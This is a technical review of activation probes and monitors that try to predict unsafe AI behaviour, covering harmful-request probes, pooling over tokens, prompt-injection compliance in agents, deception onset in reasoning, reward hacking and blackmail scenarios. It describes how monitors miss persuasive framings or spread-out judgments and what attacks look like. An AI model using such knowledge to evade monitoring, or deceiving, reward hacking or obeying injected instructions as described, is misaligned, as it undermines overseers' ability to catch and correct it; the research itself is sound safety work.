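If V contains every function, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it equals the highest Barber–Agakov bound that a linear probe can give. Kim and colleagues' information scores for wax and rice therefore estimate linearly usable information.

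Encryption shows why the restriction matters. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but an opponent without the key can use almost none of that information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting the message adds no information but makes much of the existing information usable.

In the corridor example, the robot's position x carries 1 bit about the label, but a linear probe can use none of it. Suppose an encoder instead outputs the distance from the centre, |x|. The distance contains strictly less information about the robot than x does, because it omits the side of the corridor. But a linear probe on |x| separates safe from unsafe perfectly, so it can use the whole bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that, in general, a computed feature can have more usable information than its source without violating the data processing inequality.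 Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that if a representation encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form, it can hold a lot of information even though a simple probe can use little of it.

Subhnil and colleagues report a case of this in a real model. They tried to separate maths problems that were beyond Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from problems where one bad step had ruined the attempt. A classifier on the model's hidden states from six layers reached an AUROC of 0.646, below the 0.666 of the best baseline that used no hidden states. The same type of classifier reached 0.721 when given the output of transcoders, networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Both inputs are computed from the same text, so the longer list cannot contain information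 that the text lacks. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the list's length accounts for part of the gain, but they did not test a random encoding of the same length.

### What a single activation can leave out

An activation in Qwen3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they total 65,536 bits, which can store fewer than 4,000 arbitrary tokens word for word. An agent's log can run to 100,000 tokens, so the activation can hold only part of it. Recording whether the agent has read a confidential file takes only one bit, which easily fits. But the model is trained to predict text, and if the file has no bearing on the next few words, it may not have learned to copy that bit to the current position.

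The fact is then missing from z_t but still present at the position where the agent read the file. The model can retrieve it from there at the next token, so the agent may act on information that a probe at the current token could not detect. A probe that reads more positions, or reads the position where the model uses the fact, might recover it.

If the surrounding software has deleted the file reading from the context, a monitor with its own copy of the log still has that information. Even a better probe could recover only as much of it as the remaining text reflects.

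Neither the activations nor the full log can supply facts that were never in the transcript, such as which unmarked files in the earlier example were confidential.

An activation z_t can predict a label Y as well as the full text so far, s_t, if P(Y = 1 | s_t) is a function of z_t. Subhnil and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the corresponding condition on their probe's input representation. They do not test whether it holds, and they note that reading two fixed layers at the last token of each step can discard information about the outcome.

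### Harmful requests at two positions

Mishra and colleagues tested how much the choice of token position matters. They started with Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built in 2025. It is based on the finding that language models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. The harmfulness signal is at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal is at the last token before the reply, after a few formatting tokens that are the same for every request.

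Latent Guard needs no training beyond averaging. For each layer, it stores the average activation of 100 harmful requests that the model refused and the average of 100 harmless ones that it answered. It scores a new request by how much closer the request's activation is to the harmful average than to the harmless one, averaged over all layers.

The study covers 38 probes of this and other types, half at each position, and 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary test prompts, nearly every method was close to perfect, including a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 reworded requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. Harmful requests came with slang, persuasive justifications or jailbreak wrappers (text meant to trick the model into complying). Some harmless requests had the same wrappers, and others had violent-sounding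 words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

In their comparison, Mishra and colleagues treated the model's own refusal as a monitor. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every other monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught | Link to the model's own decision (Π) |
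| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's refusal | 32.1% | 1 |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% | 0.09 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | 0.42 |
| Refusal direction, just before the reply | 44.5% | 0.44 |
| Linear probe, just before the reply | 30.1% | 0.12 |
| Word-count classifier | 23.9% | 0 |
| Sentence embeddings with a small network | 34.9% | 0 |
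| Llama Guard 3 (a separate safety model) | 39.5% | 0 |

The linear probes, the word-count classifier and the sentence-embedding classifier in the table each had 2,000 training examples per class. The refusal direction is a line through activation space from harmless to harmful requests, and earlier research had linked it to refusal.

Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts across the 15 models, compared with 32% for refusal. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The gain was clearly positive in 12 models and clearly negative in none.

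Π measures whether a monitor's score follows the decision of the particular model it is attached to. Take two models, A and B, and the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score ranks the prompts that A refused above those that A answered, and π_BA the same for B. Then

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If the two scores depended on the prompt in exactly the same way, a ranking that put A's refusals at the top would put B's refusals at the bottom, so π_BA = 1 − π_AB and Π = 0. A score that follows each model's own decision gives a positive Π.

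Every probe with Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal, by a median of 4 to 10 points, while no probe with Π of 0.18 or less gained more than 3 points. No probe had Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The gain therefore occurs where the probe tracks the decision. Latent Guard did no better than a plain refusal direction at the same position.

The effect of extra training data supports the same conclusion. A linear probe applied just before the reply beat refusal by 8.2 points when trained on 100 curated examples per class. Its gain shrank to 3.2 points with 500 examples, and with 2,000 it fell 2.5 points below refusal. More labels should improve a probe that detects harm, but here they moved the probe away from the refusal decision, with Π falling from 0.25 to 0.12, and its advantage disappeared.

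A probe on the decision can beat the decision itself because the probe outputs a continuous score, which can flag a prompt that the model nearly refused. The reply shows only whether the model refused. Part of the gain also arises because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases. When they had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The check did not focus on the replies that Latent Guard flagged, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from real misses by the model.

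Such a monitor takes little compute and gives an early estimate of what the model will do, but it is a poor independent check on the model. If a persuasive framing leads the model to comply, the monitor's score drops along with the chance of refusal. Gemma-3-12B explained common techniques for fabricating invoices when asked about invoice fraud under the pretext of fraud prevention, and Latent Guard did not flag the request at either position.

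At the end of the request, the probes are mostly independent of the decision, but they barely outperform text classifiers trained on the same data. Their one clear advantage is on harmful requests with persuasive justifications, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the probe did better in all 15 models. For these requests, the model's processing made information easier to use than it was in the embeddings.

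These results don't establish a minimum error for the activations. With 2,000 examples per class, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.65 at the end of the request. Measuring the same difference between averages at a single layer raised this to 0.741, and letting the probe learn its direction raised it to 0.806. Latent Guard's low score therefore came from how it reads the activations. Mishra and colleagues tried only averages, linear probes and networks with one hidden layer, each at one of two positions, and they note that these methods would miss a judgment spread over several tokens.

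### Pooling over tokens

A probe can cover many positions by combining their activations or scores into one, which is called pooling. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared three ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The researchers trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on disguised requests, including 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from a model during an earlier red-teaming exercise.

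Their simplest probe averages the activations over all tokens. This works badly on long inputs because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average. Suppose w·h_t is 5 for ten dangerous tokens and −3 for the other 990. The average is −2.92, which gives a final score of 0.051, compared with 0.047 for a prompt with no dangerous tokens.

The moving-average probe uses the same trained weights but scores each token separately, with s_t = σ(w·h_t). It then computes

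m_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·m_{t−1}, starting from m_0 = 0,

and takes the highest m_t as the score of the whole prompt. In the example, the ten dangerous tokens score 0.993 each. If they are consecutive, the moving average climbs to 0.99. A single stray token with the same score would lift it only to about 0.52, so the smoothing filters out isolated errors.

A token's weight in the moving average halves with each new token and is below 0.1% after ten. The probe keeps older information through the maximum, which never falls. The maximum can record that something dangerous appeared, but it can't combine steps that look harmless alone. If reading a file and sending an email each score low on their own, the maximum stays low unless the activations at the email already reflect the file.

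The third probe reads only the activation at the last token, but the prompt now ends with a question asking whether the input contains harmful biological information. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant parts of the context at that token.

The moving-average probe and the probe with the added question performed about equally well. Their performance fell between that of two separate classifiers, which used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The plain average did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%. The added question makes the model process extra text, so Cunningham and colleagues' illustrative figures put its extra compute at about 3%, compared with 0.1% for the moving average. They did not test any of these probes against attackers trying to evade them. The red-teamers had targeted other models and did not know about the probes.

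Later work keeps the idea of taking a maximum. The production probe for Claude also uses a moving average, and Kramár and colleagues address a similar problem in attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. They found that these probes raise too many false alarms on long contexts. Their MultiMax probe takes the single highest token score for each of its heads and adds the results:

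score = Σ_h max_j ( v_h · y_j )

Here y_j is a processed version of the activation at token j, and v_h is the learned direction for head h. A short harmful passage then counts in full, no matter how long the surrounding text is. The ten-token windows in the selected probe smooth the scores much as the moving average does.

Taking the maximum score across tokens makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because each extra token is another chance for one. If one harmless token in 100,000 got an alarming score, independently of the rest, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger the alarm 1% of the time and a log of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. A threshold that suits chat messages may therefore be too low for long agent runs.

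### Denoising steps are not actions

Diffusion language models provide another kind of sequence. They start with a reply of blanks and fill it in over many denoising steps, each of which processes the prompt and the whole draft again. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe does better with activations from all these steps than with those from the last step alone. Both versions of the probe used activations averaged over tokens.

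The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, for linear probes on the last step and on the average of all steps.

| Model | WildGuardMix: last step → all steps | ToxicChat: last step → all steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 → 85.3 | 74.6 → 76.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 → 87.6 | 76.0 → 77.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 → 87.4 | 75.0 → 76.1 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 → 79.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |

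Using all steps helped in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 1 to 2 points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. When Liu and colleagues trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on a third dataset, from OpenAI, the average of all steps did worse than the last step, by 1.5 points for the base model and 2.5 for the instruct model.

These results provide little evidence about action history, because the labels describe the prompt, which is fully visible at every denoising step. Each step gives another reading of the same request, and the errors in those readings probably overlap a great deal. An agent's earlier actions, by contrast, can reveal facts that the current step does not show.

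Most of the improvement in the full D²-Monitor comes from how it uses the activations from the steps. It counts the steps at which the linear probe's score is close to its threshold and sends prompts with many such steps to a larger probe, trained only on difficult cases. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, this raised F1 by 2.2 to 2.5 points on average compared with applying the same larger probes to every prompt, although both methods had the same activations from all steps.

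### Reading every earlier state

Subhnil and colleagues gave their probes the activations from many steps of a long chain of reasoning. They recorded 144,000 attempts at hard maths problems by each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and split each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. Their confidence probe is a small transformer that takes the activations from layers 23 and 24 at every step so far and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

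On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states, and the probe fell short. But adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe picked up something that those features miss.

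The comparison is between activations and text features, so it does not show how much the earlier activations contribute. They could help, since each may hold details that the latest one lacks. Measuring their contribution would require training the same probe on the latest activation alone.

A harder task was to find the step that ruins an attempt. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, between 4 and 16 times per point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If V_t is the success rate from step t, the best rate still ahead is

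V*_t = max_{t′ ≥ t} V_t′,

and the failing step is the first one at which V*_t is 10% or less.

A probe trained on the smaller model's activations from the complete attempt, including everything after the failure, came within two steps of the failing step in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the attempt did so in 46.9%, and none of the ten training runs beat it. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one version of the training and gave no clear gain in the other. For the larger model, the one probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

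The activations may still contain the answer. Labels based on a few restarts per point are noisy, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would score on them. The recorded activations were also misaligned, so in about half of the attempts the activation meant for the final step came from an earlier step.

A probe's results also depend heavily on its training. With the larger model, the confidence probe missed 81% of the attempts that one step had ruined, but only 47% of the wrong attempts that had stayed recoverable throughout. It gave a ruined attempt a higher score than a recoverable one with probability 0.76. For a second probe on the same activations, trained partly on the success rates from the restarts, that probability was 0.40. The two probes also differed in other design details, so the training labels may not explain the whole reversal.

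A monitor that runs during the attempt faces a further limit, because V*_t depends on steps the model has yet to write. Subhnil and colleagues prove that a function of the text so far can give V*_t exactly only if that text already determines it, meaning that the variance of V*_t given s_t is zero. They did not measure this variance, so they do not claim that it explains the weak results. If the variance is positive, adding every earlier activation to the probe's input cannot reduce it, because those activations are all functions of s_t.

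## Can an activation probe predict an unsafe action before it is chosen?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate sampling step then draws one at random. A probe that runs before the draw can read everything the model has computed, but not which token will be drawn.

Suppose an agent has a 0.4 probability of taking an unsafe action in some context, and an engineer restarts it from that context 1,000 times. Apart from hardware rounding differences, the activations before the action is sampled are the same in every run, so a monitor that reads them gives every run the same score. If it accepts the runs, it misses about 400 unsafe ones, and if it flags them, it stops about 600 safe ones. Its error rate is therefore at least 40%, and its AUROC on these runs is 0.5.

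Let q(c) be the probability of the unsafe action in context c. Every monitor that decides before the draw has an error of at least

E[ min( q(C), 1 − q(C) ) ],

even if it reads the whole context and every activation. This is the part of the error floor that comes from outcomes not yet determined. Only a monitor with the sampler's random seed could do better, by working out the draw in advance.

Seeing the action removes this part of the error if the action alone determines the label. Suppose the agent emails a file outside the organisation with probability 0.4, and every such email is unsafe. A monitor that checks the email before it goes out can be right every time. Now suppose only the 75% of these emails that contain confidential files are unsafe, and the monitor can't tell which they are. The minimum error is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 before the action is sampled, and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 once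 the monitor sees the action.

The minimum error also depends on the temperature T, which controls how random the sampling is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. If a single token decides between the two actions, T = 0.7 turns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.64. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so this source of error disappears. This makes the agent more predictable but not safer, since an unsafe action with probability 0.6 would then happen every time.

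### How early the outcome settles

In some contexts, a model's answer varies widely between runs of the same prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of prompts that asked whether to interview a job candidate, then selected eight prompts with variable answers. On those eight, the model said "yes" 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across prompts. If q is the probability of "yes" on a prompt, the minimum error for that prompt is ½ − |q − ½|. The average of |q − ½| is at most √(0.146² + 0.037²), or 0.15, so a monitor that guesses the answer before the model starts writing is wrong at least 35% of the time on these prompts. Because the prompts were selected for their variability, this figure doesn't indicate how common such large minimum errors are.

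On average, a monitor's minimum error falls or stays the same as the model writes, because each sentence gives the monitor more to read. For example, if the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.4 and the next sentence moves it to either 0.9 or 0.1, the minimum error drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured p(k) for deception. They put four open reasoning models in five settings where lying is advantageous but nobody asks for it, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. From each selected point in a model's reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. In 16% to 58% of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised this share by more than 0.3. The first such jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning on average.

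The jump is often visible in the text. Human raters read excerpts from runs that ended in deception. The majority prediction was deception for 26% of excerpts that stopped just before the decisive sentence and 79% of excerpts that included it. A monitor that detects this sentence can still act before the deception happens, but by then the model has already written down its decision.

In other cases, the choice seems mostly settled from the start. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, linear probes could detect whether it would call a tool, with over 90% confidence for both models on both benchmarks. The probes became less accurate during the reasoning. Each later context contains the earlier one, so the later activations must have held less of the information in a form the probes could use. The probes may have scored well initially by distinguishing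 tasks that obviously need a tool from tasks that don't.

### Attacked agents that comply and attacked agents that resist

Rishabh Sinha tested for this kind of shortcut in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, a study of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to delete a file.

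Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. Of these, 240 contained an attack and 40 were clean. The agent's next tool call followed the attacker's instructions in 141 of the attacked cases and did not in the other 99. Sinha took activations from layer 20 at the two steps before the tool call. Like Latent Guard, the probe scores a new case by whether its activations are closer to the average for the 141 unsafe cases or the average for the other 139.

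The probe flagged all 141 unsafe actions in advance, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent resisted the attack and 18 of the 40 clean cases. An alarm therefore raised the probability of an unsafe action only from 50% to 55% (141 of 258 flagged cases). The probe's AUROC was 1.000 for separating resisted attacks from clean cases, but 0.672 for predicting which attacked agents would comply.

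The training data can produce this result even if the activations contain a clear signal of compliance. Suppose an attack in the context shifts the activation by 10 along one direction, and upcoming compliance shifts it by 1 along another. The unsafe cases then average (10, 1). The other cases, 99 resisted attacks at (10, 0) and 40 clean cases at (0, 0), average (7.1, 0). A resisted attack is 1 away from the unsafe average and 2.9 away from the other, so the probe flags it. If the training set contains only attacked cases, the averages are (10, 1) and (10, 0), which differ only in the compliance direction, so the probe has to use that signal.

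Sinha retrained the probes in this way, on the 141 attacked agents that complied and the 99 that resisted. The AUROC of the same type of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The same activations supported a much better ranking, so the first result came from the training contrast and not an information floor. Part of the gain from 0.672 to 0.853 comes from the change of classifier, but Sinha did not report a logistic probe trained on the mixed cases for comparison.

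The agent ran at temperature 0, so random sampling adds nothing to the minimum error in this experiment. The remaining error must come from the probe, the small training set or information missing from the activation at that layer and token.

Two other models gave similar results only after retraining. The table shows AUROCs. In the last column, the training and test data share no user tasks.

| Model | Mixed training: attacked or clean | Mixed training: comply or resist | Attacked cases only: comply or resist | Same, on new user tasks |
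| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

For Mistral, 313 of the 353 cases without an unsafe action were resisted attacks, so the clean cases had little influence on the average. This may be why its mixed probe learned compliance. But the proportions were similar for OLMo, whose probe learned both distinctions, and they don't explain why Mistral's probe ranked clean cases above attacked ones. It is hard to tell what a probe has learned from mixed cases without testing it on each distinction separately.

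The activations had little advantage over the text. A classifier on word and word-pair frequencies, trained on the same attacked cases, reached an AUROC of 0.855 for Qwen, and 0.780 on new user tasks. Qwen's own estimates reflected little of this information. When Sinha prompted it to estimate how likely it was to comply, its answers reached only 0.615, although it identified attacks almost perfectly.

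The retrained probes are also far from ready for use. When set to catch 90% of the unsafe actions, the logistic probe also flagged 34% of the attacks that the model resisted. On attacks with four other wordings, its AUROC fell to 0.572, while the simpler probe based on averages still had 0.756. None of the attackers tried to evade the probes. The labels in this benchmark come from the tool names, so a rule that checks the name makes no errors once the call is visible, and a probe is useful here only if its earlier warning is worth the false alarms.

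### Probes outside their training contrast

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper by Fomin, David and LeVi listed on the ICML 2026 website, reports three negative results.

A direction in activation space separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000, but it gave no warning of what the model would do. The score never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the reply already began with unsafe text and the model continued in the same way, or in 143 contexts just before the model's turn. A threshold set on one dataset can be badly placed for another even if the scores still rank cases correctly, so these results rule out the monitor as built but don't show that the direction carries no useful information.

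The second test used probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of similar unsafe openings. The probes identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 points above always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one domain and testing on another gave no gain in five of six combinations, although a probe that had learned a general sign of future misbehaviour should have worked across domains.

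The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B's activations, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. It compared two runs that began with the same text. The activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as they would be in any transformer. If the later input decides whether the model blackmails someone, no earlier activation can show which run will lead to blackmail.

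Sinha suggests that a poor training contrast could explain negative results like these, but did not rerun the experiments. This explanation fits the Qwen direction best, because Fomin and colleagues built that direction from a difference between models. It fits the Llama probe less well, because that probe was trained to predict future behaviour.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can learn which task an agent is doing the same way it can learn whether someone has attacked the agent. Researchers have studied this mostly for wrong answers and failed coding tasks, which are not unsafe actions, but the same statistics apply.

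*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times, failing once on the easy one and nine times on the hard one. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful runs gives 100 pairs. The failed run has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the successful run has the higher score in one. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

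In general, let w be the share of these pairs in which both runs come from the same task. Then

AUROC(pooled) = w · AUROC(within tasks) + (1 − w) · AUROC(between tasks).

In the example w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and it is zero when each task has only one attempt. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure barely measures how well a probe can tell apart two runs of the same task.

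Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published probe that, after only four tokens of reasoning, seemed to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. On a public set of 128 problems, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut compared 256 attempts at the same problem, for each of 22 problems with enough failures and successes, the AUROC was 0.496. Scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981 on the pooled set, without reading the attempt itself.

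As with the attacks, Bulut retrained the probe on the right contrast, this time by subtracting each problem's average activation. Within problems, the AUROC was still 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. A separate analysis found most of the signal in three problems. In two, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered without reasoning. Retraining helped little here, which is plausible if the first four tokens determine very little about the rest of a long attempt.

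A probe may be able to detect more by the 48th token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The test used 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A probe on the first 48 tokens scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, and a classifier using the text of those tokens did so in 75%.

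Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. They trained linear probes to predict failure from the last token's activation at four layers, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen.

They also built a baseline from the token count so far, its logarithm and the turn count. On the Laguna runs, this length baseline beat the best activation probe in pooled AUROC at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503. Length reflects which task the agent is doing, but it hardly distinguishes failing from successful runs of the same task. The activations encoded length and the name of the software project almost perfectly, so a probe trained on pooled runs can use both as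 shortcuts.

The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more for these probes, but not a weaker signal. The results also do not establish the minimum error for monitors that read activations, because every probe was linear and read a single token. The same study tested EarlyEval, a published monitor. Before the agent's first action, when no run-specific information exists, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500.

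Later in a run, more of the outcome can already be determined. Among 63,657 runs by Llama 3 models that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 through twenty turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (correlation −0.66), but the models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

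Knowing which tasks are hard helps decide where to spend computing time, but deciding whether to stop a run early requires information about that run. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the Laguna runs with simulated monitors, early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. These thresholds reflect wasted tokens, so they don't apply directly to a monitor that prevents harm.

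### Reward hacking in context

A model's activations can also reflect a tendency to misbehave when it currently has no opportunity to do so. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied reward hacking, where a system raises its measured score without doing the intended task, in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples. The agents then played a text-based household game with added actions that let them cheat, such as choosing an easy grader.

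A classifier used the models' activations to score how strongly each reasoning step resembled reward hacking. A model's average score did not reliably predict how often it exploited the game. The model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score, 0.966, but exploited the game in only 1.9% of its actions, while a model trained on half hacking examples averaged 0.894 and exploited it in 45%.

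Wilhelm and Kao next predicted whether the agent's next action would be bad in a broad sense that included invalid moves. Summaries of the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous type of action and whether an exploit was available, raised this to 0.667. Uncertainty alone reached 0.601, so the improvement was not due to context alone. For explicit exploits, the activation score alone reached 0.769 and the full set of features reached 0.756, so the added features did not improve the ranking.

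The exploit figures also pool model versions with exploit rates from 0.3% to 45%, so a monitor could do well by identifying the version, just as a failure predictor can identify the task. Within the half-and-half version, the activation score reached 0.834 at one reasoning-length setting, which suggests that it can also distinguish moments in one agent's behaviour. But that test had only 39 exploits, and Wilhelm and Kao reported the best of several sets of features.

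### Comparing runs from the same situation

These studies suggest a common way to test a monitor, which is to check whether it scores unsafe runs higher than safe runs of the same situation. The matched scenes in the ball-and-maze experiment allow the same kind of comparison, except that the researchers changed the hazard themselves.

Sinha's attacked cases share the type of attack but not the user's task, and each ran once. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from recognising tasks in which the agent tends to comply with the attack. The drop from 0.853 to 0.795 on new user tasks is consistent with this. Recognising such tasks would still help an operator see where the agent needs closer supervision, but it would not show which of several attempts at the same task will go wrong.

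If the runs share everything up to the draw, every monitor has an AUROC of 0.5, and the test can't distinguish a good probe from a bad one. The comparison is informative only once the runs differ, either in the model's sampled text or in new input. A researcher can resample from many points along each run, as Merrill and Srivastava did, to estimate how much of the outcome is settled at each point. The researcher can then compare a probe's error with the minimum possible error at that point instead of with zero.

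Rare harm makes the test expensive, because only situations with both outcomes count. If an unsafe action has probability q, the chance that r attempts include at least one safe and one unsafe run is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r.

With q = 0.4, ten attempts almost always produce both. With q = 0.01, ten attempts produce both in fewer than 10% of situations, and an even chance requires 69 attempts.

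## How do monitors use past actions and outcomes, and what do they gain?

A monitor that reads past steps can outperform a probe because the history lowers the minimum error. But it may also do better because it has a larger model, better labels or a different kind of input, none of which changes the probe's minimum error. Published comparisons often change several of these at once, so a higher score alone does not show that history helped. The four systems below use the past in different ways: as a running safety state, as statistics of recent actions, as prediction errors, and as a learned summary.

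### A running safety state

The monitor of Dhodapkar and Pishori stores the three facts it tracks about an agent as variables. Data exposure d has five levels (none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials). Tool escalation t has four (reading only, writing files, running code and using the network). Reversibility r has three (full, partial and none). When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules assign it the values (d′, t′, r′), with a language model deciding the 15% of steps that the rules don't cover. The monitor then updates its state:

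(d, t, r) ← ( max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′ )

Twelve further rules turn the state into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

Suppose an agent has read only internal notes, so its level is safe. It then opens a sensitive file of customer complaints, which raises its exposure to "sensitive" and its level to mild. Next, it proposes to email a summary, which uses the network and can't be undone. The running maximum keeps exposure at "sensitive", so the state becomes (sensitive, network, irreversible), which counts as violated under the rules. If the agent had read only the internal notes, the same email would have put it at mild. The running maximum records the earlier read, as the one-bit log does in the file example.

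To give a warning before the email, the monitor needs a forecast. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a Markov chain, a model in which the next risk level depends only on the present one. In their 285 training runs, an agent at mild stayed there on the next step with probability 0.74, moved to elevated with probability 0.13, and went straight to violated with probability 0.13. Let v_h be the probability of a violation within h steps. Then

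v_h(mild) = 0.13 + 0.74 · v_{h−1}(mild) + 0.13 · v_{h−1}(elevated).

An agent at the elevated level commits a violation on the next step with probability 0.07, so v₂(mild) = 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 0.24. The probability of a violation within five steps is 0.46. The monitor stores these values in advance in a separate table for each category of task, and raises an alarm when the value for the current level exceeds a threshold.

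Under the Markov assumption, the forecast depends only on the current level, so an agent that has just opened its first sensitive file gets the same forecast as one that has worked safely with such files for ten steps. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly in 75.3% of steps, but accuracy rose to 81.6% with the last two levels and 83.6% with the last three.

The three variables also lose information, because they don't record which data went into which message. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, then reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. If the rules class the deletion as irreversible, the state is again (sensitive, network, irreversible), and the monitor records a violation although no sensitive data left the organisation.

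Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 new runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that flags risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language-model judge, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Running state with Markov forecast | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The monitor warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. However, it also takes the task category as an input, and the category nearly determines the outcome. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 code-debugging runs did.

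The test runs are a fifth of the data, with the same mix of categories and outcomes, so they should include about 20 research runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. A rule that flags every run in these two categories, without reading any actions, would match the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates exactly. It would detect 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%).

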